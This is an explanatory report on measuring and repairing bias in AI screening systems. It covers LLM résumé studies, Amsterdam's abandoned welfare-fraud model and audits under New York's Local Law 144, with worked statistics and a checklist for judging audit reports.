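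An assessment should test the answer format the organisation uses and any it might switch to. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six formats on 210 résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. The paper found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes. When a model compared two applicants, their order affected which one it chose, so an employer that uses side-by-side comparisons should run each one in both orders.

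The measured gap also depends on the full prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no gap between Black and White applicants when short prompts told models not to discriminate. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading commercial models. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

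Stricter selection can also widen a gap simply because more applicants score just below the threshold. Suppose a model gives every woman one extra point out of 100. If applicants need 60 points and 5 in 1,000 women would otherwise score 59, the extra point raises women's selection rate by 0.5 percentage points. If applicants need 80 and 60 in 1,000 women would otherwise score 79, the rate rises by 6 percentage points. A test that uses a different threshold from the one used in practice can therefore miss most of the gap.

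The assessor should also check that each group appears with the same files. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, changing the wording of the prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. The apparent effect arose because the two groups had been paired with different applications, and it fell to 0.01 in a like-for-like comparison. Developers can change an online model without telling customers, so the organisation should record the date and model version for every test and repeat the tests regularly.

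### Adding error rates

Where outcomes are known, the assessor can make an ordinary table of outcomes for each group. An employer could run the model on the original applications of people it later hired and compare the answers with how well those people did the job. A hospital could compare the model's advice with diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. These files contain real differences between people, so this test could reveal that a model underrates Nigerian degrees. The earlier cautions about biased labels and unseen outcomes still apply.

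An assessor who has no data on outcomes can invent applicants whose relative merit is known. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took real job advertisements and, for each one, wrote a résumé that met every requirement. They made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. The model could choose either applicant or abstain.

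| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

To compare groups, the assessor makes the better applicant Black and the other White in half of the pairs, and reverses this in the rest. If the model picks the better applicant 95% of the time when that person is White but 88% when that person is Black, it overlooks stronger Black applicants more often. Castleman and colleagues found similar error rates across race and sex. The models should have abstained when the applicants were equally qualified, but when those applicants' résumés mentioned, say, an award from a Black professional association, the models chose White men 14% of the time and members of the other groups 24% on average.

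These tests are easier than real hiring. On real résumés posted online, the models picked the better applicant 9 percentage points less often. The method also uses a longer list of qualifications as a stand-in for doing the job well, so it can't show whether a model undervalues a qualification that one group tends to have.

### Fixing the prompt or the model

The easiest fix is to tell the model to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues tried this and asking for reasons, but neither reduced bias consistently across models. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Karvonen and Marks used four instructions against bias, and gaps still appeared once they added realistic details.

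Reading a model's explanations can't replace measuring its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex in these cases. Removing names doesn't eliminate the bias, because models also responded to membership in a historically Black college's alumni group.

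Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. They compared the average numbers for texts about Black and White people, and the difference gave a "direction" associated with race. They did the same for sex. Suppose the average position along the race direction is 2 for one group and 6 for the other. The repair moves every applicant to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the rest of the representation alone:

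new representation = old representation − (position − midpoint) × direction

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, including the gap caused by college membership. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of closed commercial models can't apply it themselves. It would be risky in medicine, where the right treatment can depend on the patient's sex.

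Another team got weaker results. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) describes averaging the race-related part of the model's representation across a batch of applicants. This cut bias in simulated university admissions by 37% to 57% in one small model and by 32% in another, but the representations of race did not carry over well to other settings. An organisation that tries this method should repeat the paired test with its own prompts. It should also check error rates for each group, because a model that ignores names can still misjudge applicants' qualifications.

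## A complete assessment: Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it for bias, repaired it, tested it again and abandoned it after a live trial. Outsiders can follow each step because the city released its code, documentation and results by group to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Such evidence is unusual because few independent evaluations exist of AI systems that public agencies use (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026).

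The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021 (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

### The model and the consequences of a flag

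The model, called Smart Check, was meant to replace caseworkers in the first screening of applications. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. None was a protected characteristic, and the developers left out postcodes because they can indicate ethnicity. The model calculated a score for each input and added the scores together, so staff could see how much each input contributed to the total. Applications with a total score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

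According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late during an investigation.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping residents out of debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

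*Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) found Amsterdam more careful than Rotterdam, which had used a less explainable model. Amsterdam explained its choice of inputs and measured bias, but did not explain why it used machine learning when simple written rules would have been easier to understand. The paper also points out that every possible input correlates with protected characteristics to some degree.

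### Groups, labels and training data

Lighthouse obtained results for eight ways of dividing applicants: by sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood and part-time parenthood. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood, a serious omission after the childcare scandal. Lighthouse later found that Rotterdam's model was also biased against parents.

None of the eight comparisons combined two or more characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

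The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them.

More than half of the training cases had a positive label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The true share of problem applications was probably even lower. A city adviser's figures indicate that more than half of investigations into applications found nothing wrong, which would put the share below 3.5%. The city's council of welfare recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

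### The first model's results

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures give the first model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
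| False positive rate: share flagged among people who did not warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong (100% minus precision) | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

These figures are enough to work out the base rates. The second and third rows count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals, so dividing the third row by the second gives the share of each group that did not warrant investigation:

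- Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is about 60%
- Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is about 47%

The full table of outcomes follows, here for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

Both non-Dutch and Dutch applicants could make a valid complaint about the model. It flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to warrant it. Among Dutch applicants, 137 of the 346 flags were mistaken, a higher share than among flags of non-Dutch applicants.

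The table also shows that the predictions were weak. The model classified 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly, but flagging all of them would have been correct for 60%.

The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The way they chose cases to investigate could explain why a model trained on those cases was biased against non-Dutch applicants. Suppose that 47 Dutch and 47 non-Dutch people have a problem application, and caseworkers find all of them by investigating 100 Dutch and 78 non-Dutch people. The two groups are equally honest, but 47% of the Dutch cases have a positive label, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch ones. A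 model trained on these records would learn to associate inputs typical of non-Dutch applicants with higher risk, because caseworkers had investigated more Dutch people without good reason.

### The city's choice of metric

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged (the third row of the first table). An unjustified investigation can be frightening, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected another metric, the share of flags that were wrong, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

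The chosen metric is also more practical because it requires outcomes only for people the model flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it did not flag had done nothing wrong.

But it can hide unequal treatment of honest people when base rates differ. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, matching the Dutch one. Only 40.3% of non-Dutch people in these data did not warrant investigation, so their false positive rate would still have been 13.7 / 40.3 = 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch people. The city would have met its standard, but honest non-Dutch applicants would have been about a third more likely than honest Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged.

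This objection matters much less in everyday use, when few applications have problems. If 97% of each group did not warrant investigation, wrongly flagging 13.7% of each group would mean a false positive rate of 14% for both. The two metrics gave different results in Amsterdam's test because its data contained so many applications that warranted investigation.

### The repair and its side effects

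The city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the investigation-worthy label.

After the repair, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same share of wrongful flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

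Reweighting did not address the gap between men and women. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened this difference. The city could not have noticed because it had not tested this group. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

Lighthouse goes too far in concluding from this that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorem about conflicting metrics only rules out making all of them equal across groups when base rates differ, so all the gaps can still shrink together. Suppose the base rates are the same as before, and a more accurate model flags 400 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 100 wrongly, and 320 of 1,000 Dutch applicants correctly and 90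 wrongly.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 points | 9 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 8 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4 points | 1 point |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6 points | 2 points |

Lighthouse's description fits Amsterdam, where the city shifted flags from one group to another without giving the model any new information. If the city had only dropped the weakest flags against non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have moved closer to the Dutch one. But the remaining flags against them would have been right even more often, which would have widened the gap in the last row.

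Lighthouse also calls the trade-off between groups unavoidable, but no theorem supports this claim. The harm to parents was a side effect of one set of weights. The city could have looked for weights that reduced both gaps, though it might not have found any.

### The 2023 pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse also found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed.

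The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its research site. It reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's account, because more investigations with the same success rate would normally mean more false positives. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because Lighthouse published its results by group, but it also depends on the city. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned totals. The staff could not fully reproduce their own earlier results, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

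The pilot also lacked a good comparison. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not see which of the same applicants the caseworkers would have flagged.

### Why the repair did not carry over

**The threshold** of 0.56 probably explains the extra investigations. The training data had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a positive label in that data, or odds of 1.27 (56 / 44). If only 7% of new applications warrant investigation, multiplying those odds by 7 / 93 gives odds of 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people who were more likely than not to warrant investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. This assumes that problem applications in the pilot resembled problem applications in the training data, and that the other applications resembled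 the other training cases.

Lighthouse considers this fault easy to fix but doesn't think it accounts for the new bias. The fault could still have contributed, and a threshold sweep on the pilot data would show whether it did.

**The drop in positive cases** can't have caused the reversal by itself, although a changed population is a popular explanation for failures like this one. In the test, the repaired model wrongly flagged equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch people. If the base rates were those of the first model's figures, the false positive rate was still about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch people. Had these rates carried over to new applicants, almost all of whom are honest, the pilot would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants, but it wrongly flagged a smaller share.

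However, the honest people in the two datasets may have differed. Everyone in the training data had given an official a reason to investigate. An honest applicant with a complicated housing situation is more likely to be in those files than one with a simple application, and weights that work for applicants with complicated situations may not work for those with simple applications. The city could have checked this by including a random sample of ordinary applications in its training and test data.

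**The labels** could have produced the reversal without any change in the model. During the pilot, staff decided whether each flag was justified. If they confirmed flags against non-Dutch applicants more readily, fewer of those flags would have counted as wrong, and the model would have seemed biased against Dutch applicants. Blind relabelling of a sample of flagged files would test this.

**Chance** is also a serious possibility, because 1,600 applications is a small number for this purpose. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, close to the first model's figure for Dutch applicants. A figure 22% higher for women would be 17.1%:

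gap = 17.1 − 14.0 = 3.1 points

95% interval = 3.1 ± 1.96 × √(0.171 × 0.829 / 800 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 800) = about −0.5 to +6.6 points

The interval includes zero, so a gap of this size could be due to chance in who applied that summer. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,170 women and 2,170 men, nearly three times as many people as the pilot had. The model may have been fairer than it looked, but the pilot was too small to establish that either. The city's word "inconclusive" fits these numbers better than a claim that the model had definitely become biased against women.

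### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm whose pilot had shown "enormous bias". The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

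Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also accepted that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. At the pilot's pace, a year would have brought in roughly 4,000 to 6,400 applications, about enough to detect the gap between women and men. But a model that might discriminate would have kept triggering investigations for another year. The city could have avoided this by hiding the model's scores from caseworkers, letting them decide which applications to investigate, and having reviewers check a sample of the cases where the model and the caseworkers disagreed.

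Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Meuwese and colleagues also think that anyone who measures an algorithm's bias should examine the manual alternative. The objection is fair, but it is a better argument for reforming the caseworkers' screening than for this model, which had not proved any better.

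The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed the project from early on and told the city in March 2022 to stop. It considered processing every applicant's data disproportionate for finding such a small number of irregularities, and it called the use of age discriminatory. The city removed age and several other inputs but went ahead. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, was not surprised by the result. She did not defend the caseworkers either, and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

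Elected politicians had little say before the launch. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, when it had already been in development for years. She argues that the city never settled political questions such as when profiling is justified, and that it could have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person.

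Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart had recommended ending the project shortly before Groot Wassink ended it, because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. People it wrongly flagged would receive an offer of help they did not need instead of a visit from an investigator.

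## Judging an assessment made by others: New York's hiring audits

Amsterdam released enough material for outsiders to check its figures. More often, an employer or a job applicant sees only a finished report by an auditor whom the software's maker or user chose. New York City was the first place to require such reports on commercial hiring software, and the published ones show how these audits can go wrong.

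### What Local Law 144 requires

Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants or helps choose staff for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates a rate for each group:

- If the software selects people, this is the group's selection rate.
- If the software gives scores, it is the "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone in the data.

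The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't cover age, which is the basis of the collective claim against Workday, so these audits contain nothing about age.

The employer has to publish a summary that includes the source of the data, the size of each group and the number of people whose group is unknown. The law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. However, the city doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product.

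For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software's output replaces staff judgement, outweighs every other criterion or overrules staff. Two companies could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use meets these conditions.

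Employers also have a legal reason not to publish. An impact ratio of 0.70 on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers who disclose one. One continuing violation can bring fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more. The published audits therefore probably look better than the missing ones would.

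### The study of 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some organisations had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. They copied the results into one dataset and checked each entry against the original.

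In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier count, 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be true because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. Some low ratios will also come from groups too small to tell a gap from chance, and the four-fifths rule doesn't account for this.

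The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used "test data", and the researchers couldn't tell what the rest used. The law allows test data when real records are too few, but the city sets no standard for them. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, so the impact ratios calculated from those scores are no evidence about the hiring software. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

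Basic facts were often missing too. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer began using the software in 86%. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, which readers can check for themselves.

### Pooled employers and the wrong threshold

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same product, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed some data or is using the product for the first time. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose name is on the report. Audits of the vendor HireVue's software that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted seemed to include results from the same analyses.

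*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling results across positions can hide. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, whose software scores how applicants play online games. Across all positions, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested positions separately, about 11% of the 772 with enough Black applicants to test had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. A quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to that 11% of positions.

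This is strong evidence against relying on pooled figures, especially as pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. Like the New York audits, though, it lacks race data for many applicants, in this case about 60%. Bana told a trade magazine that if a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, the average looks balanced (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

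The median causes a similar problem for software that gives scores, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the employer interviews the 200 people with the highest scores.

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 480 | 520 | 0.92 |
| Score above the employer's threshold | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |

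The audit would report 0.92 and comply with the law, but it would not show that men are more than twice as likely as women to get an interview.

### How much missing group data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, far more people were left out than included. The city forbids auditors to fill these gaps by inferring race or sex from names or addresses, which is understandable given how often such methods are wrong.

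A reader can work out how much difference the missing people could make. Say an auditor knows of 100 applicants in a group, and the software selected 40 of them. Another 50 applicants didn't state their group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all 50 belong to it and the software rejected them all, and highest if all 50 belong to it and the software selected them all:

lowest rate = 40 / (100 + 50) = 27%

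highest rate = (40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 60%

If the most-selected group has a rate of 50%, the reported impact ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.80, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. This range assumes that the most-selected group's rate stays at 50%. If some of the 50 belong to that group instead, its rate changes too, and the range can be wider.

The auditor can narrow the range by assuming that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same way as the known ones. If this group makes up a third of the known applicants, about 17 of the 50 would belong to it. The auditor can also narrow the range by counting how many of the 50 the software selected, which requires no assumption because the software produced an output for everyone.

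| What the auditor uses | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the 50 unknown applicants | 27–60% | 0.53–1.20 |
| Assumption that 17 of them belong to the group | 34–49% | 0.68–0.97 |
| Knowledge that the software selected 20 of them | 31–50% | 0.62–1.00 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied the first method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but for 70% of them the lower end of the range was below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, the share was 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many products disadvantage a group. The 70% figure covers the case where everyone missing is from one group, which is very unlikely. The 28% figure is based on the assumption that people who withhold their race are typical of those who state it, which Gerchick and colleagues doubt because of earlier research.

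A confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, and a larger sample won't reduce it if the same share of people leave the question blank. One auditor still declared that products had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor with a failing result.

### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June of that year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's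 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). Its commissioner at the time had told the City Council six months earlier that complaints were few (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. That shortage is a fair excuse for doing little. But the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, since most calls were misrouted and applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

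The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to track complaints properly, get technical help and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified.

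A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has run the department since early 2026, with a larger budget, more staff and a research division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff may catch employers who publish nothing, but an audit that pools data, uses a median threshold and leaves out thousands of people can still satisfy the law.

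### What employers and auditors say

Employers complain that the law makes them responsible for software they didn't build. Neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's model or training data. Rules also differ between places. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which advocates for free enterprise, points to the complexity of complying with both New York's audit rules and the notice duties Illinois introduced in January 2026. The complaint about access is reasonable and a good argument for putting duties on vendors too, but it doesn't excuse an employer from recording its own threshold and results, which it controls.

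Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who write for Eticas, a company that sells audits, describe auditors' frustrations in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They accept that the impact ratio is practical because it needs no labels, but consider it misleading as the only metric. They also point out that auditors depend on data from the company they audit. As a remedy, they propose that the regulator pick a few audited systems at random and run them again with the developer and the auditor present. Eticas has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but these spot checks would test auditors as well as their clients.

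They also want to abolish a rule that lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule uses a group's share of the data, but the number of people in the group matters more for whether its rate is reliable. In a dataset of 200,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 3,900, which is more than enough people for a reliable rate. With 200 applicants, the auditor would have to report a rate for a group of four. Auditors most often leave out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

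Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would restrict audits to data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. This would stop companies from choosing a flattering period, but it would also shrink the smallest groups. An auditor could report the past year first and add a longer period for groups with too few people.

### A checklist for reading a report

Someone who knows which facts a report should contain can easily spot these faults. An employer can send a vendor a list of those facts before buying.

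| The report should state | Reason to doubt the result |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the system, and the job or decision | The vendor has updated the system since, or the report covers "all roles" |
| Threshold that the organisation uses | The auditor used the median or the vendor's default |
| Source and dates of the data, and this organisation's share of them | Invented applicants, or data pooled from unnamed employers |
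| Number of people in each group, and the number selected | Percentages only, or rates that don't match the counts |
| Number of people whose group is unknown, how many of them the system selected, and the resulting range | The auditor dropped them without comment |
| Confidence interval for each gap | A verdict based on 0.80 alone |
| Main metric, the reason for it and when the assessor chose it | Only the impact ratio, although outcomes are available |
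| Repairs tried, with each group's rates before and after | Only the final version's results |
| Who did the work, who paid and what access they had | The auditor saw only a spreadsheet from the vendor |
| Date of the next check, and what would bring it forward | No date, or a new report based on last year's data |

The reader should also check whether being selected benefits the candidate. Two of the tools in the New York audits were meant to detect cheating, so selection was a bad outcome, and Gerchick and colleagues had to leave these tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

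If a fact is missing, the reader should ask for it before drawing a conclusion. A vendor with a sound assessment will have the group counts and version number available. If a vendor refuses to provide them, the buyer should treat the system as untested.

### Monitoring after release

Even a good report describes only one version of a system and the people who applied during one period. Repeating the audit each year may add little. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to use data from the same months as the earlier reports.

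Some events should trigger a new assessment whatever the latest figures look like:

- The vendor changes the model, or the organisation changes the threshold, the inputs or the prompt.
- The organisation starts using the system for another job, region or group of applicants.
- Someone discovers a fault in the labels.
- Several people from the same group make similar complaints.

Amsterdam's model shows why the second of these calls for caution. Its measured bias changed direction when the city moved from old investigations to new applications.

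Between such events, the organisation should track each group's selection rate at the real threshold, along with the number of applicants and the share whose group is unknown. Monthly figures fluctuate a lot. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply each month, and the software selects 30% of each in the long run:

standard error of the monthly gap = √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 6.5 points

A gap of 10 points in a single month is therefore unremarkable. If the employer makes ten such comparisons a month and reacts whenever a gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, it should expect about six false alarms a year. With a limit of three standard errors, or 19 points, it should expect one about every three years.

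The stricter limit catches sudden failures but misses a steady gap of 8 points. To detect a steady gap, the employer can combine the results from the past 12 months, which reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, and compare the combined gap with the tolerance it set before launch. The employer should start the running total again whenever the system changes, because results from the old version would dilute a gap in the new one.

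An organisation can calculate selection rates immediately, but it can't calculate error rates until it knows how people turned out. A lender, for example, may need two years to learn who repaid. The organisation should still calculate error rates once it has the outcomes, because selection rates can stay equal while the system gets worse at judging one group. It should also follow applicants through to the final decision.

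The monitoring plan should name a person who can suspend the system and state how staff will make decisions while it is suspended. It helps to keep the previous version in working order so that the organisation can return to it if an update is faulty.
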